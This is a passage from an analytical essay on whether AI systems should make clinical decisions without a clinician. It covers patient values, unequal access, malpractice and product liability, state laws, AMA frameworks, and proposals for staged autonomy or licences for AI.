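The possibility of repeated flaws is therefore a reason to release software slowly. If a new version started in 20 of the 1,000 practices, a month with the flaw would expose 200 patients. The same possibility is a reason to avoid using one model everywhere, because a patient who asks for a second opinion gains little if the next clinic uses the same model.

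### What patients and software don't know

When no clinician checks an AI system's output, the patient may be the last person who can reject it. Most patients can't tell whether a dose is right, so they will follow wrong advice as readily as correct advice.

One reply is that patients can't check their doctors' decisions either. They rely on training, licensing, pharmacists and the courts, and health systems could build similar protections for software. But patients can sometimes tell when a doctor is unsure. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-worded answers from language models, even inaccurate or unsafe ones. A patient treated by an autonomous system should at least know that no clinician reviewed the decision, and have an easy way to reach one.

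Many physicians are wary of patients using AI on their own. In an AMA survey (2026), nearly half strongly opposed patients using it to interpret radiology or pathology results. This finding reflects physicians' fears and doesn't measure how well patients manage with AI.

Software may also lack information that a doctor gets by examining a patient or knowing them for years. A doctor who presses on a painful abdomen can feel the muscles tighten. One who has known a farmer for 20 years may realise that "a bit sore" means severe pain. If the right decision sometimes depends on these observations and the software never receives them, it will make some bad decisions however well it reasons.

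This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. A photograph of the retina contains most of what a screening test needs, but a typed description of stomach pain does not. Many patients already see a doctor they have never met, or speak to one only by video. Software may also get through a 500-page record that no doctor has time to read. A nurse could examine the patient and enter the findings, although the software would then depend on the nurse's skill.

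A hospital can measure how much the software's missing information matters. One physician examines each patient and decides on treatment, while another decides using only what the software would receive. If they disagree no more often than two physicians who both examined the patient, the examination probably adds little for that task. If they disagree much more often, better reasoning alone won't make the software safe.

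### When the right treatment depends on the patient's values

*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) makes physicians responsible for decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. Medical facts alone can't settle such decisions. If only a clinician can connect the facts with what the patient values, software should not make these decisions.

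Suppose an 84-year-old woman has an irregular heartbeat, and that in 100 patients like her, a blood thinner would prevent four strokes a year and cause two serious bleeds. The drug is clearly worth taking if she thinks a bleed would be half as bad as a stroke, but it does her more harm than good if she thinks a bleed would be three times as bad, perhaps because she watched her sister die of one. Better prediction can improve the estimates of strokes and bleeds, but it can't determine how she weighs one against the other.

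But the values are the patient's. A doctor with ten minutes may guess what she wants, while software could spend an hour asking her and explaining the risks. The argument shows that the patient should decide, but not that a clinician has to.

The argument is stronger when the patient can't decide. A doctor may have to judge whether someone who refuses treatment understands the consequences, or whether to stop life support when the family disagrees. These decisions give one person power over another, and no later blood test or survival figure can show that the choice was right. This is the best reason to keep some decisions with people permanently, but it applies to only a small part of medicine. It gives little reason to require a doctor for every prescription renewal or eye test.

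Some patients will also want a person involved because they value human contact. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites new polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human did a final review. These preferences are a good reason to offer patients a choice, but not to forbid autonomous care to those who want it.

### AI-only care for poorer patients

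Autonomous care will probably cost less than care from a doctor. Insurers and underfunded clinics will then have a reason to offer only that, while wealthier patients keep their doctors. If the AI is worse than a doctor, the people harmed will be those least able to complain, pay for a second opinion or sue.

Supporters reply that many of these people now wait months for care or get none. If AI becomes better than doctors, as the *JAMA* article predicts, patients who insist on a doctor will be the ones with worse care.

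The reply is convincing for people who have no doctor, but not for people who would lose theirs to AI. A clinic could introduce AI for patients on its waiting list and later stop replacing doctors who retire. Regulators can reduce this risk through existing rules, because many US insurers have to show that they have enough doctors within reach of their members. If AI services didn't count as doctors under these rules, insurers could offer them but couldn't use them to meet the requirement with fewer doctors.

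Poorer patients also need access to care when the AI escalates a case. An AI that correctly identifies heart failure does limited good if the nearest cardiologist has no appointments for six months. Evaluators should therefore check whether escalated patients got care, as well as whether the AI was right to escalate them.

### Who is accountable when no clinician decides

When a doctor harms a patient, the patient can demand an explanation, sue, and complain to a board that can revoke the doctor's licence. Software can't lose a livelihood or face an injured patient, so critics conclude that decisions which can seriously injure people should belong to someone who can answer for them. *Beyond the Exam* argues that even thorough examinations and benchmarks don't settle whether an AI can be held accountable as a physician can.

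Accountability serves several purposes, however, and holding an individual doctor responsible isn't always the best way to serve each one. A company or hospital can usually pay a large claim more easily than a doctor. A hospital can stop using faulty software for every patient in a day, while a complaint against a doctor may take years. People already hold hospitals responsible for injuries, even though a hospital feels no guilt.

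An institution can therefore take on much of a doctor's accountability, but the law has to require it to. Physicians have reason to be uneasy about the current liability rules, and in the AMA's survey they ranked clear liability frameworks first among the regulatory actions that would build their trust in AI.

US malpractice law is mostly state law. An injured patient generally has to prove that a clinician owed her care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful clinician in the same field, and caused her injury. Courts have decided few malpractice cases involving AI, so lawyers reason largely from older cases. Under the ordinary rule, a doctor who follows bad AI advice remains responsible for the decision. A doctor who rejects good advice could be liable too, especially if using the tool becomes normal practice.

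If the software acts alone, there may be no clinician's decision for a court to examine. A patient can still sue the hospital for choosing or monitoring the software carelessly, but has to show what a careful hospital would have done. There is no settled standard yet for how often a hospital should audit an autonomous prescriber.

**Product liability.** The patient can also sue the software's maker, usually by showing a defect in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. This can be difficult:

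- Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI, but one trial court's ruling doesn't bind others. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that families in four states settled five lawsuits over chatbots and young people's mental health in January 2026. Settlements leave the legal question open.
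- In many states the patient has to describe a safer design that the maker could reasonably have used. One wrong answer from a language model doesn't prove that its design was defective, and the patient's experts may need records that only the company has.
- Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, FDA premarket approval, the agency's strictest form of review, blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market by less demanding routes, which generally leave more room for such claims.

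Removing the doctor from the decision may make it easier for patients to claim that a device's maker failed to warn them. The maker of a prescription device can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient, but that defence is much weaker if no doctor is involved.

Contracts can change who finally pays when a patient sues. For example, a hospital may agree to indemnify a vendor, which means covering the vendor's costs. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the AMA's liability framework targets such clauses and divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems.

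On 9 November 2026 the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, voted to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or reject its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

These proposals would help physicians more clearly than patients. Unconditional protection for doctors who reject an AI's advice could cover one who dismissed a correct sepsis warning without reading it. A fairer law would protect only doctors who had considered the advice and had a reasonable ground for rejecting it. Making vendors liable for defects would help an injured patient only if she could prove a defect.

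### The clinician who only signs

Hospitals don't necessarily solve the accountability problem by having a doctor sign everything the software produces. A doctor who has to approve 300 prescription renewals in a five-hour shift has one minute for each. If a patient is injured, the doctor's signature is on the prescription, even though other people chose the software, its data and the workload.

The AMA's October framework offers a better test. According to Kallur, it directs providers to assign accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent or reduce harm. The table applies this test to the earlier example of the man on lisinopril, assuming a doctor approved his renewal in one minute.

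| Participant | What the participant controlled | How the participant could have prevented the error |
|---|---|---|
| Software maker | Which data the software needs before it drafts a renewal | Send patients without a recent potassium result to a doctor |
| Clinic | Which drugs the tool covers, and how long doctors have to review | Require a blood result for this drug, or allow five minutes a case |
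| Doctor who signed | Approval of this renewal | Notice that there was no result, and phone the man |
| Hospital that did the blood test | The result | Tell the man and his usual doctor |

The doctor had the final authority but the least time and information. That doesn't excuse a doctor who approves prescriptions without looking. But a court that considered only the doctor's signature would give the maker and the clinic little reason to change the conditions that made the error likely.

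Doctors' representatives have sometimes accepted the broader responsibility. Medical Economics reports that a speaker on a 2025 AMA panel told physicians that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" when they use AI. The speaker also called for rules requiring developers to explain what their tools can and can't do. That information would help doctors judge a tool, but it would not give them more time during a shift.

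If software acts without a doctor's approval, nobody needs to pretend that a doctor made the decision. A hospital or developer could accept responsibility in writing, carry insurance and keep the records needed to investigate. Lawmakers could also create a fund that pays injured patients without proof of fault, as the United States does for certain vaccine injuries. Patients would be paid sooner, but developers would need some other incentive to prevent errors, such as having to contribute more to the fund after each injury.

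The European Union has made claims against developers easier. Its new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026) says that under the EU AI Act, hospitals using high-risk systems will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short if a doctor discovers a missed cancer two years later.

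The objection that no licensed person answers for the decision is therefore mostly about current institutions. A health system can meet much of it by deciding in advance who will pay, investigate and talk to the patient if something goes wrong. These arrangements won't satisfy people who think that only another person can take moral responsibility for a patient.

### State laws that restrict AI in care

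American lawmakers have mostly restricted particular uses of AI. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, counted 115 AI measures that legislatures in 30 states passed in 2026, according to KFF. Governors had signed 108 of them by mid-October. The table includes two earlier laws for comparison.

| Where | What the law does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Requires a licensed clinician to make insurers' decisions to deny care as medically unnecessary | In force since January 2025 |
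| Illinois, 2025 | Bars AI from making therapy decisions or conducting therapy with clients | In force since August 2025 |
| Eight states, 2026 | Limit insurers' power to rely only on AI to deny or reduce coverage | Enacted |
| At least five states, 2026 | Restrict AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy | Most in force; Rhode Island's starts in January 2027 |
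| California, 2026 | Requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians using AI tools keep their independent judgement | Starts in January 2027 |

The insurance laws take into account that some errors have worse consequences than others. An insurer can still use AI to approve a claim, because a wrong approval costs money, while a wrong denial can keep a patient from treatment. The same reasoning could apply to treatment itself, and software might be allowed to escalate a patient's case but not to turn a patient away.

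Laws that reserve therapy for humans work like an objection in principle, because they stay in force even if AI does well in a trial. Legislators may have passed them mainly because they thought today's chatbots were unsafe. If so, a law with a review date would fit their reasons better. For example, a state could bar AI therapy for three years and then use trial results to decide whether to renew the ban.

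State medical boards are also starting to act. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint over an AI chatbot in May 2026, the first action of its kind according to Holland & Knight. KFF reports that the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) gathered a group in October to begin drafting recommendations for boards that oversee clinical AI. In November, AMA and FSMB (2026) published the proceedings of a joint forum on oversight, liability and workforce preparation.

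Congress could still override state laws, as the Trump administration has urged. KFF thinks a broad override may be less likely once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. For now, a company that wants to offer an autonomous service nationally has to check it against each state's rules, and Utah's agreement not to enforce its own rules gives no protection in other states.

### The AMA's August and October frameworks

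The AMA developed its August framework with the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that works on health technology. The agenda of the Digital Medicine Society (2026) for a preparatory meeting in May listed physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities" as something the participants should define. The published framework instead gives physicians five "enduring responsibilities":

1. Preserve trust through human connection.
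2. Demonstrate and promote clinical judgement.
3. Lead changes in medical practice.
4. Guide the responsible use of technology.
5. Advance the profession, including by training future physicians.

The framework gives physicians a central part in deciding which responsibilities should stay with them and which the care team, patients or technology can safely support. It is not meant to preserve every task that physicians do today. But it doesn't list decisions that software may never make, so a hospital can't use it to find out whether AI may adjust insulin alone.

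The October framework is more useful for that decision. It covers AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur quotes its main principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." Providers should ask four questions:

- What clinical function does the AI perform, for which patients and in what setting?
- What shows that it can do this, and what happens if it fails?
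- What may it do, and under what human or institutional oversight?
- Who is responsible for its risks and outcomes?

Providers should revisit the questions about evidence and authority as monitoring produces new results. This is much like the staged deployment described in earlier sections, and it allows for institutional oversight as well as a clinician's approval of each case.

The framework is voluntary. It gives no figures for how much evidence a system needs for a given level of authority, so two hospitals could answer the same four questions and reach opposite decisions. KFF reports that the AMA will use the questions to guide its work on liability, licensing and regulation.

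### Staged autonomy and licences for AI

Zabolotnii and colleagues, at least two of whom work for the New York company healthPrecision, propose three levels. At the first, the AI watches for problems and alerts staff. At the second, it makes recommendations and helps prepare messages, while people review its output. At the third, it may act directly in clearly defined uses under continued supervision. They write that even the third level should not mean full autonomy.

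One design keeps a core of fixed clinical rules and adds language models around it. Cheaper models sort the cases, a stronger model examines the uncertain ones, and people review only those that remain risky or unresolved. This design and Stanford's supervising AI for ADVOCATE both save effort, but either could let through a dangerous case that looks routine.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the product. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. An AMA resolution proposed in 2026 cites the bill and Utah's pilot in arguing against independent licences for AI.

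| | AMA framework, October 2026 | Zabolotnii and colleagues | Healthy Technology Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI needs | Evidence suited to the task and the harm if it fails | Evidence of reliability before each higher level | FDA authorisation and a state's permission |
| Most it may do | Whatever the provider permits | Act in defined uses, under supervision | Prescribe as a practitioner |
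| Who is accountable | Each participant, by authority, control and knowledge | Human supervisors | Left to other law |

Licensing has some advantages. A licence would state publicly what a system may do, and a board could suspend it for every hospital at once. Under the AMA's framework, each hospital has to judge the evidence itself, and some lack the staff to do that well.

But a medical licence relies on facts about people that don't hold for software. An examination can cover only a small part of medicine, and boards trust the result partly because the candidate also spent years treating patients under supervision. A model can pass the same examination and still fail at something any new doctor could do. A vendor can also replace a model overnight, whereas a licensed doctor remains the same person. And one licensed model could treat millions of patients, far more than the 2,000 that one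 doctor may look after.

A workable licence would therefore have to cover a particular version of the system, task and group of patients, limit how many people the system could treat at first, and name a company or hospital to pay for injuries. A public authority issuing such a licence would be answering much the same questions as the AMA's four. The word "licence" might still mislead patients into thinking that the software has a doctor's general competence.

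The AMA rejects such licences, answering "Not AI" in its November article *Who can be licensed as a physician?*

### Does earned authority have a ceiling?

If an AI system's authority should grow with the evidence for it, then enough evidence should in theory justify any level of authority. Few of those who describe authority as "earned" accept that. Zabolotnii and colleagues would allow only defined uses under supervision. *Beyond the Exam* permanently excludes some decisions. The AMA lets authority grow with evidence but would never make the software a physician.

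The AMA's position is consistent if it limits the software's legal status rather than the tasks it can perform. Software could then handle renewals, screening and many other tasks under the authority of a hospital that is accountable for it. But the AMA hasn't made clear whether it would accept this. If physicians must still approve each case after the software has met every test, the software has earned very little authority. Since the AMA promises that software can earn authority, it should publish the test results it would require for at least a few common tasks.

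Some high-risk decisions may also be too rare to provide enough evidence that a system is safe. Suppose hospitals across a country make a certain decision 100 times a year. Ruling out a fatal error rate above 1 percent takes about 300 cases without a fatal error, or three years. The vendor may replace the model several times before then, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Simulated cases can help, but the software may never be given much authority over very rare decisions, even if it is good at them.

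Evidence can justify autonomy where people agree on what counts as a good result and can measure it. A missed case of diabetic eye disease, for example, is an error whoever judges it. There is no similar test for whether a hospital should stop life support when a family disagrees, so better performance alone can't justify leaving that decision to an AI system. Most tasks now under discussion are far from this kind of decision.

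### Findings that should change minds

People who think autonomy is premature should become more willing to allow it for a task if:

- A trial in real patients finds that the autonomous system causes no more serious injuries than usual care, including at clinics without specialists nearby.
- Hospitals add approval before action to a random half of cases, and it prevents no serious harm.
- The good results continue after the vendor updates the model.

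People who want wider autonomy should slow down if:

- The software makes fewer errors than clinicians but more dangerous ones.
- Physicians who examine patients often have good reason to change decisions based only on what the software knows.
- A faulty update harms many patients before anyone notices.
- Patients who had a doctor lose that doctor after an AI service arrives.
- Injured patients can't get compensation because the hospital, doctor and vendor each blame another.

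Trials matter less to people who object to fully autonomous systems in principle, but these people should still list the decisions they want to reserve for clinicians. If patients who could choose either a clinician or an AI, with the same wait and cost, often chose the AI for a decision on that list, that would be a good reason to take the decision off the list. If most still chose a clinician after learning that the AI was more accurate, people who want fully autonomous systems everywhere should accept that those patients value something accuracy figures don't measure.
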